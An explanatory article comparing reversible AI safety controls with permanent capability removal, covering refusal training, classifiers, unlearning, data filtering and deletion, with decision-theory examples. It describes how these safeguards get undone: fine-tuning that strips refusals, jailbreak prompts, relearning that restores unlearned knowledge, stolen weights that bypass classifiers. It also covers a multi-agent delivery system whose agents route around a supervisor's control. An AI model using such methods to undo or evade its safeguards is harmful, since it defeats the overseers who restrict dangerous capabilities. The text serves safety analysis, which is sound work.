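# Reversibility in AI safety measures: permanent capability removal or controls that can be undone

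## What is the choice between removing a capability and controlling it?

The reversibility of an AI safety measure is how easily someone can undo it. Developers of large AI models use many measures against abilities that could do serious harm, and these vary widely in reversibility. A company can switch off a content filter in minutes, but after destroying every copy of a model, it can only train a new one.

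Virology is the usual example of dual-use knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that the same knowledge can help a researcher create a vaccine or an attacker design a deadly pathogen. Suppose a developer has just trained a model with this knowledge, meaning that it produces correct and useful text about viruses. A vaccine laboratory and an attacker would both like to use the model, and many of their questions might look alike.

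The developer can leave the capability (the ability to do a kind of task, whether or not anyone permits it) in the model and use reversible controls, which are measures that the developer can monitor and tighten, and that their rightful operator can easily lift. Or the developer can try permanent removal, which means taking the capability out so that nobody who holds the model can easily get it back. Controls can still let the laboratory use the model for virology, while removal, if it works, denies that use to the laboratory and attackers alike. Researchers dispute how well current removal methods work.

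### Weights, checkpoints and copies

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output for a given input. During training, software runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each one. The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, uses a huge body of general data. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. The next stage, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a much smaller body of data to adapt it to a task or a manner of answering.

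Ordinary training spreads what a model learns about a subject, such as virology, across the network, so a developer cannot remove it by deleting one part of the file of weights. The whole file, however, is as easy to copy as any other. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from one moment in training or deployment, so a company that alters its model may well still have the earlier version. Easy copying also helps thieves. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

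Who gets copies of a model depends mostly on how the developer offers it. A closed model stays on servers under the developer's control, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the API without handing over the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware, fine-tune it and share the result.

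Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release the weights of a closed model later but cannot close an open-weight model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual misusers, but it does not affect copies that people have already saved. A developer has custody of a model when it alone controls all the copies, and much of what follows depends on whether the developer has kept custody.

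### From refusing a request to deleting the model

The least drastic option is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers fine-tune it on example exchanges that end in a refusal, or ask people to compare answers and train it towards the kind they prefer. This changes how the model responds but leaves the underlying capability, such as knowledge of virology, in the weights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice among the industry body's member AI companies, notes that harmful fine-tuning can undo such training, sometimes with only a few dozen examples. Refusal training can also make the model refuse ordinary medical questions.

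Screening uses a classifier, often a separate model trained for this one job, to score each request before it reaches the main model, or each answer before it reaches the user. The service blocks whatever scores too high. Classifiers can be large: Google's ShieldGemma models range from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters (roughly, weights). A linear probe needs less computation and detects warning patterns in the main model's internal calculations while it produces an answer. After an alarm, the company may also end the session, pass it to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, go to the police. If the classifier is too strict with the vaccine laboratory, the operator can raise the threshold without changing the main model.

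Access rules limit who can use a capability, rather than filtering text. A developer can check identities, offer different tiers of service and keep the riskiest functions for people it has vetted. In a Frontier Model Forum example very similar to the vaccine laboratory, verified medical researchers might get a version with fewer restrictions on discussing the characteristics of pathogens. Developers can also widen access gradually, starting with a small, closely monitored group and admitting more people as the controls prove effective.

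A company can go further and suspend the service for one customer or for everyone. It keeps the weights, so it can restart the service once it has fixed the problem.

Refusals, screening, access rules and suspension all leave the virology in the model. Unlearning is an attempt to remove it. The developer assembles a "forget set" of examples to remove and a "retain set" of examples to keep, then changes the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never learned the forget set. This can be applied to a finished model without a full new training run. However, the Frontier Model Forum lists unlearning among its exploratory methods and warns that modest fine-tuning may bring the capability back.

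Data filtering happens before training. The developer uses keyword lists and classifiers to find and discard documents on topics such as weapons development, so the model never learns from them. Filtering can't change a model that has already been trained, so the developer has to train a new one.

A developer that filters training data also has to decide which virology is too dangerous to keep and which is needed for medicine. If it discards too little, the model may reconstruct the dangerous knowledge from what remains. The Frontier Model Forum describes how a model might combine general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to assist a harmful synthesis. Discarding too much leaves the model poor at biology. Anthropic adds that filtering produces a single model with a fixed set of capabilities. Making one version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another for the public would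 require two training runs, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

Deleting the model is the most complete form of removal. The developer destroys the weights, including every checkpoint, which removes harmless capabilities along with dangerous ones such as virology. This works only if the developer holds every copy. A developer that has published its weights can delete only its own copies.

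### Where each measure acts

Two published schemes help classify these measures. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that capability control should be a goal in its own right, separate from alignment, which is the effort to make a model follow human intentions and values. They sort the methods into three layers by where they act. The data layer is the model's training material. The learning layer covers changes to the model's weights or internal representations. The system layer is everything that surrounds the model once it is in use, such as input and output filters and limits on how it may use outside tools.

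The Frontier Model Forum instead sorts mitigations by purpose into five types, four of which appear in the table. The other, supporting ecosystem mitigations, strengthens other people's defences without changing the model, for example through better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

| Measure | What changes | Layer in Siddiqui and colleagues | Type in the Frontier Model Forum report |
|---|---|---|---|
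| Refusal training | Weights, to alter the response to harmful requests | Learning | Behavioural alignment |
| Screening of inputs and outputs | Software around the model | System | Detection and intervention |
| Access rules | Who may use which version | System | Access control |
| Suspension | Whether the service runs at all | System | Access control |
| Unlearning | Weights, to erase a capability | Learning | Capability limitation |
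| Data filtering | Training data, and so the weights of the next model | Data | Capability limitation |
| Deletion | Existence of the weights | None | None |

The row for suspension involves some judgement, because neither scheme treats suspension as a separate measure. Deletion fits neither scheme, because both are about making a model safe to use rather than ending its use.

The layers do not correspond exactly to the choice between control and removal. Refusal training and unlearning both change the weights, but refusal training holds a capability down while unlearning is supposed to erase it. Siddiqui and colleagues call these suppression and removal. System-level guardrails can only suppress a capability, and refusal training and training on human preferences mostly do the same. Unlearning and the data-based methods are meant to remove it, though the paper cites evidence that unlearned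 knowledge can leave traces and come back. The paper defines capability control as "the inhibition or erasure of specific functional capacities", which covers both, but the developer of the virology model has to choose one.

Siddiqui and colleagues want hard limits on some behaviour whatever the context, such as giving detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal. Few people would object to that limit, but their paper also calls virology in general essential for vaccine development. The hard cases are those where the material developers fear is largely the same as the material laboratories need.

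Open release rules out several of the controls in the table. Tse and colleagues list gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release as powers that a developer loses when it releases a model openly. Users who run the model on their own machines can leave out the classifier, and nobody can suspend their access. The only safeguards left are the changes the developer made to the data and the weights before release, and fine-tuning can weaken the changes to the weights. For this reason, Siddiqui and colleagues regard control of the training data as the most robust defence for open-weight models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also proposes data filtering for such models. Theft puts a closed model in much the same position, except that the developer did not choose it and may not have prepared for it.

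### The principle at issue

Prefer measures that people can check and undo, unless permanence buys something that such measures cannot.

A classifier is easier to check than a removal. Developers can measure how much harmful text a classifier catches and how much harmless text it blocks, and they can repeat the test whenever attackers change their methods. To check a removal, they have to show that a capability is absent. Siddiqui and colleagues describe this as an open problem because current benchmarks often miss capabilities that fine-tuning or a cleverly worded request can still bring out. A model that fails every virology question in a test may therefore still have the knowledge.

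The exception matters mainly when a developer may not keep control of its model's weights. A developer that intends to publish the weights gains little from a filter it could lift later, because anyone else could lift it too. That developer would benefit greatly from removing the capability in a way that others couldn't reverse, if anyone can achieve this. If the model is closed and well secured, the vaccine laboratory has a much stronger claim to keep its access.

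Whether a safety measure can be undone is a separate question from whether an AI agent's actions can be undone. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by deleting a file or sending an e-mail. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort such actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. Either kind of reversibility can exist without the other. An operator may be able to lift every control on an agent within a minute, yet the agent may still send an e-mail that nobody can recall. Another agent may only edit files that have a backup, even though it runs on a model from which the developer has tried to permanently remove a capability.

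## How can reversibility be defined for a trained model?

A developer that promises to undo a change to a model could be promising to restore the model's exact weights, its behaviour, the developer's power to restrict it, or the state of the world before the model contributed to some harm.

Suppose the developer of the virology model fine-tunes it to answer more freely, finds that it now gives dangerous answers, and loads the checkpoint from before the change. This restores the exact old weights and the old behaviour. But the developer still can't restrict any copy of the freer version that was stolen in the meantime, and anyone who read the dangerous answers still knows what they said.

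### Weights, behaviour and the world

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, argues that after ordinary fine-tuning, only a saved checkpoint or fresh training can bring a model back. Konduru writes a model as f(x; θ, φ), where x is the input, θ is the core set of weights from pre-training, and φ is a separate set of add-on weights for some particular behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning overwrites θ. Because the same weights serve many behaviours at once, nobody can work backwards from the new values to the old ones with any guarantee of success. If the developer instead freezes θ and trains only φ, it can detach φ later and have the original model again. (The frozen θ is in effect a checkpoint that nobody had to set aside.)

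Konduru also proposes a measure of how well a rollback worked, the Recoverability Factor:

RF = 1 − D(original, recovered) / D(original, adapted)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one model's output probabilities differ from another's on a chosen set of inputs. The score is 1 if the rollback restores the original behaviour exactly and 0 if it achieves nothing. Konduru gives the full range as 0 to 1, but a rollback that moved the model further from the original would score below 0.

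This argument shows only that restoring the exact original weights requires a saved copy. It gives a developer little reason to expect a removal to hold, because an attacker can use any weights that answer virology questions as well as the originals did.

Restoring the world to its earlier state depends on people outside the system. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exactly restoring something that an AI agent has changed. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the party restoring it must be able to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. For a model, a checkpoint meets the first condition and control of the servers meets the second. One leaked copy violates the third condition, even if the developer still has the checkpoint. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a refund,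 which a company can reverse, though the customer has still received the money.

Even a successful restoration can erase changes worth keeping. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring an entire saved file also erased legitimate edits made after the agent's change. Similarly, a developer that returns to last month's checkpoint loses every improvement made to the model since then, including any safety training.

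### Forgetting that relearning can undo

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, define the reversibility of unlearning by the model's behaviour. They test it by relearning, or fine-tuning the unlearned model to restore the lost capability.

Their definition compares three versions of a model's weights: θ₀ before unlearning, θᵤ after it, and θᵣ after relearning. E(θ, T) is the performance of weights θ on a set of tasks T, for example the percentage of correct answers. The performance drop after unlearning is

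Δᵤ(T) = E(θ₀, T) − E(θᵤ, T)

and the gap left after relearning is

Δᵣ(T) = E(θ₀, T) − E(θᵣ, T).

Xu and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic if Δᵤ is much greater than zero on both the forget tasks and the retain tasks, meaning the model has lost harmless abilities along with the targeted ones. It is non-catastrophic if Δᵤ on the retain tasks stays close to zero. Forgetting is reversible if relearning brings Δᵣ on the forget tasks close to zero, and irreversible if that gap remains large. These two distinctions give four regimes. A developer that wants to permanently remove a model's knowledge of dangerous virology but keep the rest of its biology knowledge needs irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting.

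The relearning has to be limited, since anyone with the original training data and enough computing power could train the model again. Xu and colleagues allow only a brief fine-tuning run, without the pre-training data, on no more material than the forget set contained. That material comes from the forget set itself (the worst case for the defender), the retain set, or unrelated text.

One of their cases uses Yi-6B, an open-weight model with about six billion parameters. The forget set consisted of computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. Their basic unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses training so that each step makes the model's predictions on the forget set worse. In this case they added a penalty for drifting from the original model's output on the retain set.

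Before unlearning, Yi-6B scored 78.9% on the forget set. Unlearning at the highest of the four learning rates tested (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights) cut this to 66.2%. Fine-tuning once on the forget set then brought it back to about 77%. The drop after unlearning, Δᵤ, was therefore 12.7 points, and the drop that remained after fine-tuning, Δᵣ, was only about 2, which makes the forgetting reversible.

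Xu and colleagues also sent the model long series of removal requests, like those a company might receive over a model's lifetime, and this did far more damage. The table shows one run for each regime. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Regime | Run on Yi-6B | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after relearning | Retain set after unlearning |
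|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | One request, gradient ascent with retain-set penalty | 66.2% | About 77% | 52.7% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, gradient ascent, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, gradient ascent, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Irreversible, non-catastrophic (apparently) | 50 requests, changes to selected weights only | 27.8% | 31.5%, using unrelated text | 51.4% |

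The two catastrophic runs look much alike straight after unlearning. An evaluator who tested only at that point would conclude that both models had lost the material and nearly everything else. But relearning restored one model to slightly above its original score and did almost nothing for the other.

"Close to zero" is imprecise, and Xu and colleagues concede that exact thresholds are hard to set. They say single requests lower the retain-set score by 2 to 5 points, but it fell by 12.8 in the run in the first row, so "non-catastrophic" understates the loss. They give another run as an example of easily recoverable forgetting, but in that run unlearning lowered the forget-set score from 78.9% to 71.6% and relearning recovered none of the loss, leaving the score at 71.2%. The definitions are clear enough to be useful, but anyone who applies them to a safety claim should state in advance how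 large a gap counts.

### What changes inside the model

Accuracy did not distinguish the two collapsed models, so Xu and colleagues also looked at the models' internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers fed in many texts, treated each layer's activations as a cloud of points, and compared these clouds before and after unlearning.

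Two of their measures use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between the main directions before and after, so a value near 1 means that the direction has hardly changed. PCA shift measures how far the activations have moved on average, within the plane of the two main directions. The researchers average the length of this movement over all layers to get a single number, the mean PCA distance.

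A third measure, centred kernel alignment, shows whether inputs that produced similar activations before unlearning still do so afterwards. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (nearly identical). The fourth, Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. Severe unlearning reduces this sensitivity, so many weights lose their influence on the output.

All four measures barely changed after a single removal request but diverged after 100. The mean PCA distance on the forget set averaged about 12 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, where relearning worked, and about 133 at 3 × 10⁻⁵, where it failed. Unlike accuracy, this distance therefore signaled the risk of failure before anyone tried relearning.

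Xu and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified network in which unlearning adds a change Eᵢ to the weights Wᵢ of each layer i. The effect on the output is roughly the sum of each change's separate effect, the combined effects of pairs of changes, and so on. When the changes are small or confined to a few layers, the separate effects dominate. A small change near the output can then ruin the model's answers while the earlier layers still hold the information. When the changes are large and spread over many layers, the combined effects accumulate, and a brief fine-tuning run cannot reverse them. Xu and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and it fits their results.

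The mean PCA distance does not transfer well between models, though. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, relearning could not raise the forget-set score above 0.2% when the distance was about 34. In the larger Qwen3-14B, the score recovered to 77.0% at a distance of about 40. An evaluator would need to calibrate the distance on each model before using it to judge reversibility.

Xu and colleagues came closest to the ideal in the last row of the table. They combined gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set with WAGLE, which estimates which weights matter most to the forget set and concentrates the changes there. Relearning on unrelated text raised the forget-set score by less than 4 points. The same approach gave similar recoveries of about 5 points on Qwen3-8B-Base and about 7 points on Llama-3-8B.

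They are right to call the result only "seemingly" irreversible, because these trials withheld the forget set, which restores a model faster than anything else. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore most of the performance. The harmless abilities also suffered, with a retain-set loss of 14 points. WAGLE resisted restoration by unrelated text much better than plain gradient ascent did, but a determined attacker would look for data closer to the forget set.

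Two developers could apply the same unlearning method to the same kind of model and get different degrees of forgetting, depending on what each model had learned beforehand and in what order. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes unlearning on versions of Llama-3.2-3B that had been through six different sequences of earlier training. In all six, the model became less likely to produce the unlearned text, but in only two did it also become less likely to produce paraphrases of that text.

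### When a control operates but no longer works

Xu and colleagues use "reversible" to describe a failure in which somebody can get back a capability that the developer meant to remove. In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, Han and Boyle (2026) use the word for something a supervisor wants. They call a system reversible if an authorised supervisor can withdraw a capability, keep it withdrawn while the system adapts, and later restore useful work under fresh authority. The supervisor reverses the system's ability to produce a particular effect, though any knowledge behind that ability may remain.

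Han and Boyle use a delivery network as an example of a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents share a job. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out the vehicles, and repair agents maintain the communication links. At first, every delivery needs a new route, so the supervisor can stop deliveries in one region by withholding routes there, without stopping them elsewhere.

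As the agents improve, checkers start to save verified routes as reusable plans, and repair agents learn to restore failed links. The next time the supervisor closes a region, vehicles keep arriving there because a checker sends a saved plan to a dispatcher over a repaired link. Every agent has stayed within its role. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but this no longer stops the deliveries. Han and Boyle call such a control "operable but ineffective".

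The control failed because it withheld fresh routes, which had created the capability to deliver but were no longer needed once the system could use stored plans. Han and Boyle suggest a gate at the point of dispatch that refuses any vehicle without a current authorisation for its region. The gate will work however many plans the checkers keep, as long as every dispatch passes through it. The supervisor needs to test the gate and bring it into use before withholding routes stops working. Routine figures can't be used to predict when that will happen, since deliveries speed up and agents follow the rules whether or not the gate is there.

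The formal definition generalises this. Let h stand for the system's history and current state, and A(h) for the interventions that the supervisor has the authority and resources to make. For an intervention J, Risk(J) is the worst-case probability that the prohibited effect still happens, over a fixed period and a stated range of ways in which the agents might adapt. Service(J) is the useful work that continues. Given a risk ceiling ε and a service floor u, the interventions that do the job are

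F(h) = { J in A(h) : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u }.

The system remains reversible as it grows if F(h) contains at least one intervention at every step. The intervention can change between steps, so a supervisor can retire an old control once another has replaced it. The service floor excludes total shutdown, which would otherwise qualify because it satisfies any risk ceiling.

The same test can apply to a single model. For the virology model, the prohibited effect might be an attacker obtaining usable instructions for making a virus deadlier, and the service floor might be the share of the vaccine laboratory's questions that the model must still answer. While the developer has custody, a stricter classifier may satisfy both conditions. After a theft, the classifier still runs and passes its tests, but the thief's requests don't go through it. If the stolen copy alone puts the risk above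 the ceiling, F(h) is empty, because none of the developer's interventions, including closing the service, reach the copy.

Han and Boyle also distinguish a control that works from one that the supervisor has good grounds to trust. An intervention is effective if it belongs to F(h) for the system's actual history h, and justified only if it belongs to F(h) for every history h consistent with the supervisor's records. If nobody logged that a dispatcher had delegated its authority, the gate may be working, but the supervisor cannot use the records to rule out a delegate that bypasses it. Similarly, a developer's classifier may be working, but a developer that has lost track of a few checkpoints cannot rule out that one of them is running without it.

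Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. The worst-case risk will be hard to estimate for any real system, because a test covers only the adaptations someone thought to try. Still, to use the definition, a supervisor must name the effect, the ceiling and the floor beforehand, which isn't required to claim that a system is "controllable".

### The cost of undoing, for two parties

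Whether a measure is reversible depends on who wants to undo it and what resources they have. A complete claim about reversibility includes the party, such as an attacker, the data, computing, time and permission available to them, and whether they can restore the capability to near its original level. The reversal requirement for a party is the minimum resources they would need to do this.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues illustrates how reversibility can depend on a person's access to the model, although it was not designed to show this. They tried to recover material from a version of Yi-6B that had gone through 100 removal requests and scored 0% on the forget set. Rewording the questions, using a standard jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) and supplying five worked examples from the forget set all failed to raise the score above 0.03%. Storing the weights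 at lower precision, which has revived unlearned material in other models, also failed. Relearning raised the score to 78.2%. A customer who could only send prompts would have found the forgetting irreversible, while anyone with the weights and the forget set could have undone it. The comparison makes unlearning look somewhat better than it is, because this model had also collapsed on harmless tasks and nobody would have offered it to customers.

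The type and amount of data mattered just as much. With a tenth as much data as the forget set, fine-tuning on forget-set data restored the score to 67.3%, but fine-tuning on unrelated text left it at 0.02%. With as much data as the whole forget set, unrelated text raised the score to 65.7% and retain-set data raised it to 75.9%. An evaluator could have declared the same model either safely unlearned or almost fully recoverable by choosing how much fine-tuning to allow.

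The next table applies this to the measures a developer can choose from. It separates attackers who can only use the service from those who have a copy of the weights, because this difference in access often affects reversibility more than the choice of measure does.

| Measure | What the rightful operator needs to undo it | What an attacker with access to the service needs | What an attacker with the weights needs |
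|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | An earlier checkpoint, or more fine-tuning | A prompt that gets round the refusal | Fine-tuning, sometimes on a few dozen examples |
| Screening | A change of settings | A request or answer that the classifier misses | Nothing |
| Access rules | A change of permissions | A false identity or a stolen account | Nothing |
| Suspension | A restart | A break-in | Nothing |
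| Unlearning | An earlier checkpoint, or relearning | A prompt that revives the material, if one exists | Fine-tuning, with the forget set or a larger amount of other text |
| Data filtering | The discarded documents and more training | A way to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt | The missing documents and more training |
| Deletion | A new model, trained from the start | No service remains to attack | Nothing, if the copy left before the deletion |

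A measure protects against attackers to the extent that it is hard for them to undo. But the operator may need to undo it to correct a mistake, such as a classifier that turns away the vaccine laboratory. Making this harder for the operator does not in itself make anyone safer, so the goal is a measure that is easy for the operator to undo and hard for an attacker.

A safety measure can be easier for the operator to undo than for an attacker only if the operator has something the attacker lacks. For screening, access rules and suspension, that is custody of the weights. Once the weights leak, the operator loses this advantage, and the attacker may even have the easier job, since the operator still has to change a setting and perhaps get approval.

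A developer may be able to reverse unlearning more easily than an attacker because it has the right data. If the forget set consists of private records that only the developer holds, an attacker has to retrain the model on other material, which restores the capability more slowly. This is less of an obstacle in virology, because much of the relevant text is in published papers.

The operator's advantage may also come from a checkpoint saved before the unlearning. A developer that releases only the unlearned model can use that checkpoint to restore the capability at once, while everyone else has to make the model relearn it. But the checkpoint is then worth stealing, because it still has the capability.

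If someone steals a copy of the model before the developer deletes its own, the thief keeps the capability, while the developer has to pay for a new training run to get it back.

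## Why prefer measures that can be undone?

A developer that removes virology knowledge from its model may learn a year later that the model was never good enough to help an attacker. The developer has then lost a useful capability without making the model safer, and if it kept no earlier checkpoint, it must pay for new training to restore that capability. Had it left the knowledge in place and used a classifier to block dangerous requests, it could simply loosen the classifier. Economists worked out the general form of this argument in the 1970s, in work on wilderness and farmland.

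### The value of deciding later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract of wilderness that might be worth developing. Nobody can turn a developed site back into wilderness, and the planner does not yet know how much the untouched land is worth but will know more later. Preservation is therefore worth more than the usual comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests, because a planner who preserves the land can still develop it. Economists call the extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information that comes from delaying an irreversible commitment. The result holds even for a planner who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in 1974 and called it the irreversibility effect.

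Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a short proof for all-or-nothing choices. Let x₁ and x₂ be the choices in two periods, where 1 is the irreversible act and 0 is holding back. Z is the unknown state of the world, Y is the news that arrives between the periods, and U is the resulting benefit. Someone who acts at once gets

V(act) = E[ U(1, 1, Z) ]

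and someone who waits gets

V(wait) = E[ max over x₂ of E( U(0, x₂, Z) | Y ) ].

Y does not appear in the first line because a person who has already acted has no decision left to make with the news. In the second line, more informative news can raise the value but cannot lower it, since the person can ignore it. So if waiting is better than acting when the person expects poor information, it is also better when they expect good information.

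For the virology model, removing the capability is the irreversible act if the developer keeps no copy that still has it. If the developer keeps one, removing the capability from the public model is closer to a suspension, and most of this argument against removal no longer applies.

People seem to follow the same logic without doing the algebra. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* that laboratory subjects took positions that were easier to reverse when they expected more information before their next choice.

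### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the virology capability gives its lawful users 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 0.3 chance that it is dangerous, meaning that an attacker who gets past the controls could do serious harm with it. After the first period, the developer learns whether it is dangerous. If it is, the controls have a 0.1 chance of failing in each period, and a failure does 300 units of harm on the same scale.

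A safe capability is therefore worth 10 per period, and a dangerous one is worth 10 − 0.1 × 300 = −20. The developer can remove the capability now, keep it for both periods even if it proves dangerous, or control it now and remove it later if it proves dangerous.

| Course | Total if safe (chance 0.7) | Total if dangerous (chance 0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
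| Keep for both periods | 20 | −40 | 2 |
| Control now, decide later | 20 | −20 | 8 |

Keeping the capability whatever happens is only slightly better than removing it. Deciding later adds 6 to the expected value, all of which comes from the 0.3 chance of avoiding a loss of 20 in the second period.

The result depends on how well the controls work. If p is the chance that they fail in a period, controlling the capability now and deciding later is worth 17 − 90p, so removal is better once p exceeds about 0.19. A developer that ignored what it would learn later would compare removal with keeping the capability permanently, which is worth 20 − 180p, and would remove it at any p above 0.11. Between 0.11 and 0.19, that developer would remove a capability it should have kept for another period.

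Tests are rarely this reliable. If the developer's test after the first period gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the value of deciding later falls from 8 to 5.4. If the test is no better than a coin toss, the value falls to 2, the same as keeping the capability whatever happens. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues more generally that delay helps only if the later decision will be better informed or the action will become more worthwhile, and that delay often has downsides of its own.

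### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, came to a similar preference from the history of large technical projects. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Society can easily control a technology early on but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

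Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open and to favour decisions with a low "control cost", the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they prove wrong. He also wanted mistakes to be discovered quickly.

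A classifier does well by these standards, but retraining a model after a mistaken removal does badly. Training a leading AI model from scratch has all four of the warning signs of inflexibility that Collingridge found in projects such as nuclear power stations and the US space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

The second half of the dilemma is a problem for anyone who wants to control a capability now and decide later, because people come to rely on things that work. By the time the developer learns that the virology capability is dangerous, vaccine laboratories may have built their software around it, and the developer may be reluctant to remove it. In the worked example, if there is an even chance that the developer keeps a dangerous capability in the second period for this reason, the value of deciding later falls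 from 8 to 5. If the developer is certain to keep it, the value falls to 2, because the option to remove it is then worth nothing.

Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to identify the people a technology will affect or give them any influence. The worked example has the same weakness. It adds a benefit of 10 and a loss of 300 as if both fell on the same person, but the laboratory and the developer receive most of the benefit, while strangers bear most of the loss. The developer also holds the option. A positive total therefore doesn't settle whether the developer is entitled to run the risk for another period.

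### When the harm is permanent too

Somebody may steal the weights while the developer waits to learn more, and the developer cannot get them back. This contradicts the assumption so far that only removal is irreversible.

Suppose that, if the capability is dangerous, there is a 0.1 chance that a thief copies the weights in the first period. The developer then discovers the danger and removes the virology from its own model, but the stolen copy still has it, and there is a 0.5 chance that someone uses that copy to do harm of 300 in the second period. This risk lowers the expected value of both options by 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 300 = 4.5. Controlling now and deciding later falls from 8 to 3.5, and keeping the capability for both periods falls from 2 to −2.5.

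Waiting is still better than removal in this version, but not if the chance of theft is above about 0.18. A much larger harm would also make removal better, even without theft. If a failure of the controls caused a harm of 3,000, waiting would be better only if the chance of failure in each period were below about 2%. When the possible harm is a pandemic, a developer may not be able to show that its controls are that reliable.

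*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two irreversibilities that work in opposite directions. A power company that installs scrubbers to clean its exhaust cannot recover the money if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years even if emissions later fall sharply, which is a reason to act early. An AI developer faces both kinds, since permanently removing a capability is like installing scrubbers and leaking a model's weights is like emitting greenhouse gases.

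*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) models two irreversibilities, permanent pollution and the sunk cost of cutting it. If pollution is permanent and cutting it involves no sunk cost, a society that expects to learn faster should pollute less today. Once part of the cost is sunk, faster learning can justify either more or less pollution today. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, likewise find no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty is small, because the two irreversibilities have opposing effects. The principle of keeping options open is therefore not enough to choose between removing a capability and controlling it. The developer has to estimate which loss is more likely and larger, the harm from keeping the capability or the benefits lost by removing it.

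Pindyck's own model shows how strong the case for waiting can be when harm arrives gradually. The social cost of pollution, θ, drifts at random, and a government can pay once to end emissions. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis says it should pay when θ reaches a certain level. With uncertainty and a sunk cost, Pindyck multiplies that level by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is the positive root of

½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ − r = 0.

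Here σ is the volatility of θ, α is its average growth rate and r is the discount rate. If r is 4% a year, α is zero and σ is 20%, γ is 2. The government should wait until the damage is twice the level that would justify acting under ordinary analysis.

That result doesn't carry over easily to stolen weights. In Pindyck's model, the government watches the damage change and can step in at any moment, so waiting a little longer adds only a little damage. A theft can happen in one night, and the developer may not notice it for months.

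The developer can also suspend the service for the first period, keep the weights offline and decide in the second. This gives up the first period's expected net benefit of 1, so if the developer learns just as much and nobody can steal the stored weights, suspension is worth 7. That is slightly less than the 8 from controlled use with no theft, but twice the 3.5 from controlled use with theft. Even if offline storage isn't perfectly secure, suspension beats controlled use as long as it lowers the chance of theft by more than about two percentage points. Pindyck reports a similar finding from another of Kolstad's climate models, in which temporary cuts in emissions did better than permanent ones.

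### Where the irreversibility effect fails

Epstein's proof covers someone who must either act or hold back, but many decisions are matters of degree. For example, a developer might offer the virology capability to ten laboratories or to ten thousand. In such cases, learning can have surprising effects.

In one of Epstein's models, a planner can permanently pave over any share of a stretch of farmland. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land it paves at first, as Arrow and Fisher would predict. In another model, a consumer chooses how much to spend now and how much to save at a return that will become clearer later. Spending is irreversible, but expecting better information makes the consumer save more only if relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value to the consumer, is below 1. Above 1, the consumer saves less, because better information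 will improve later decisions and so give the consumer less reason to worry about the future.

A developer could reason like this second consumer. If it expects to understand the dangers of virology models much better next year, it may feel safe releasing the capability more widely this year.

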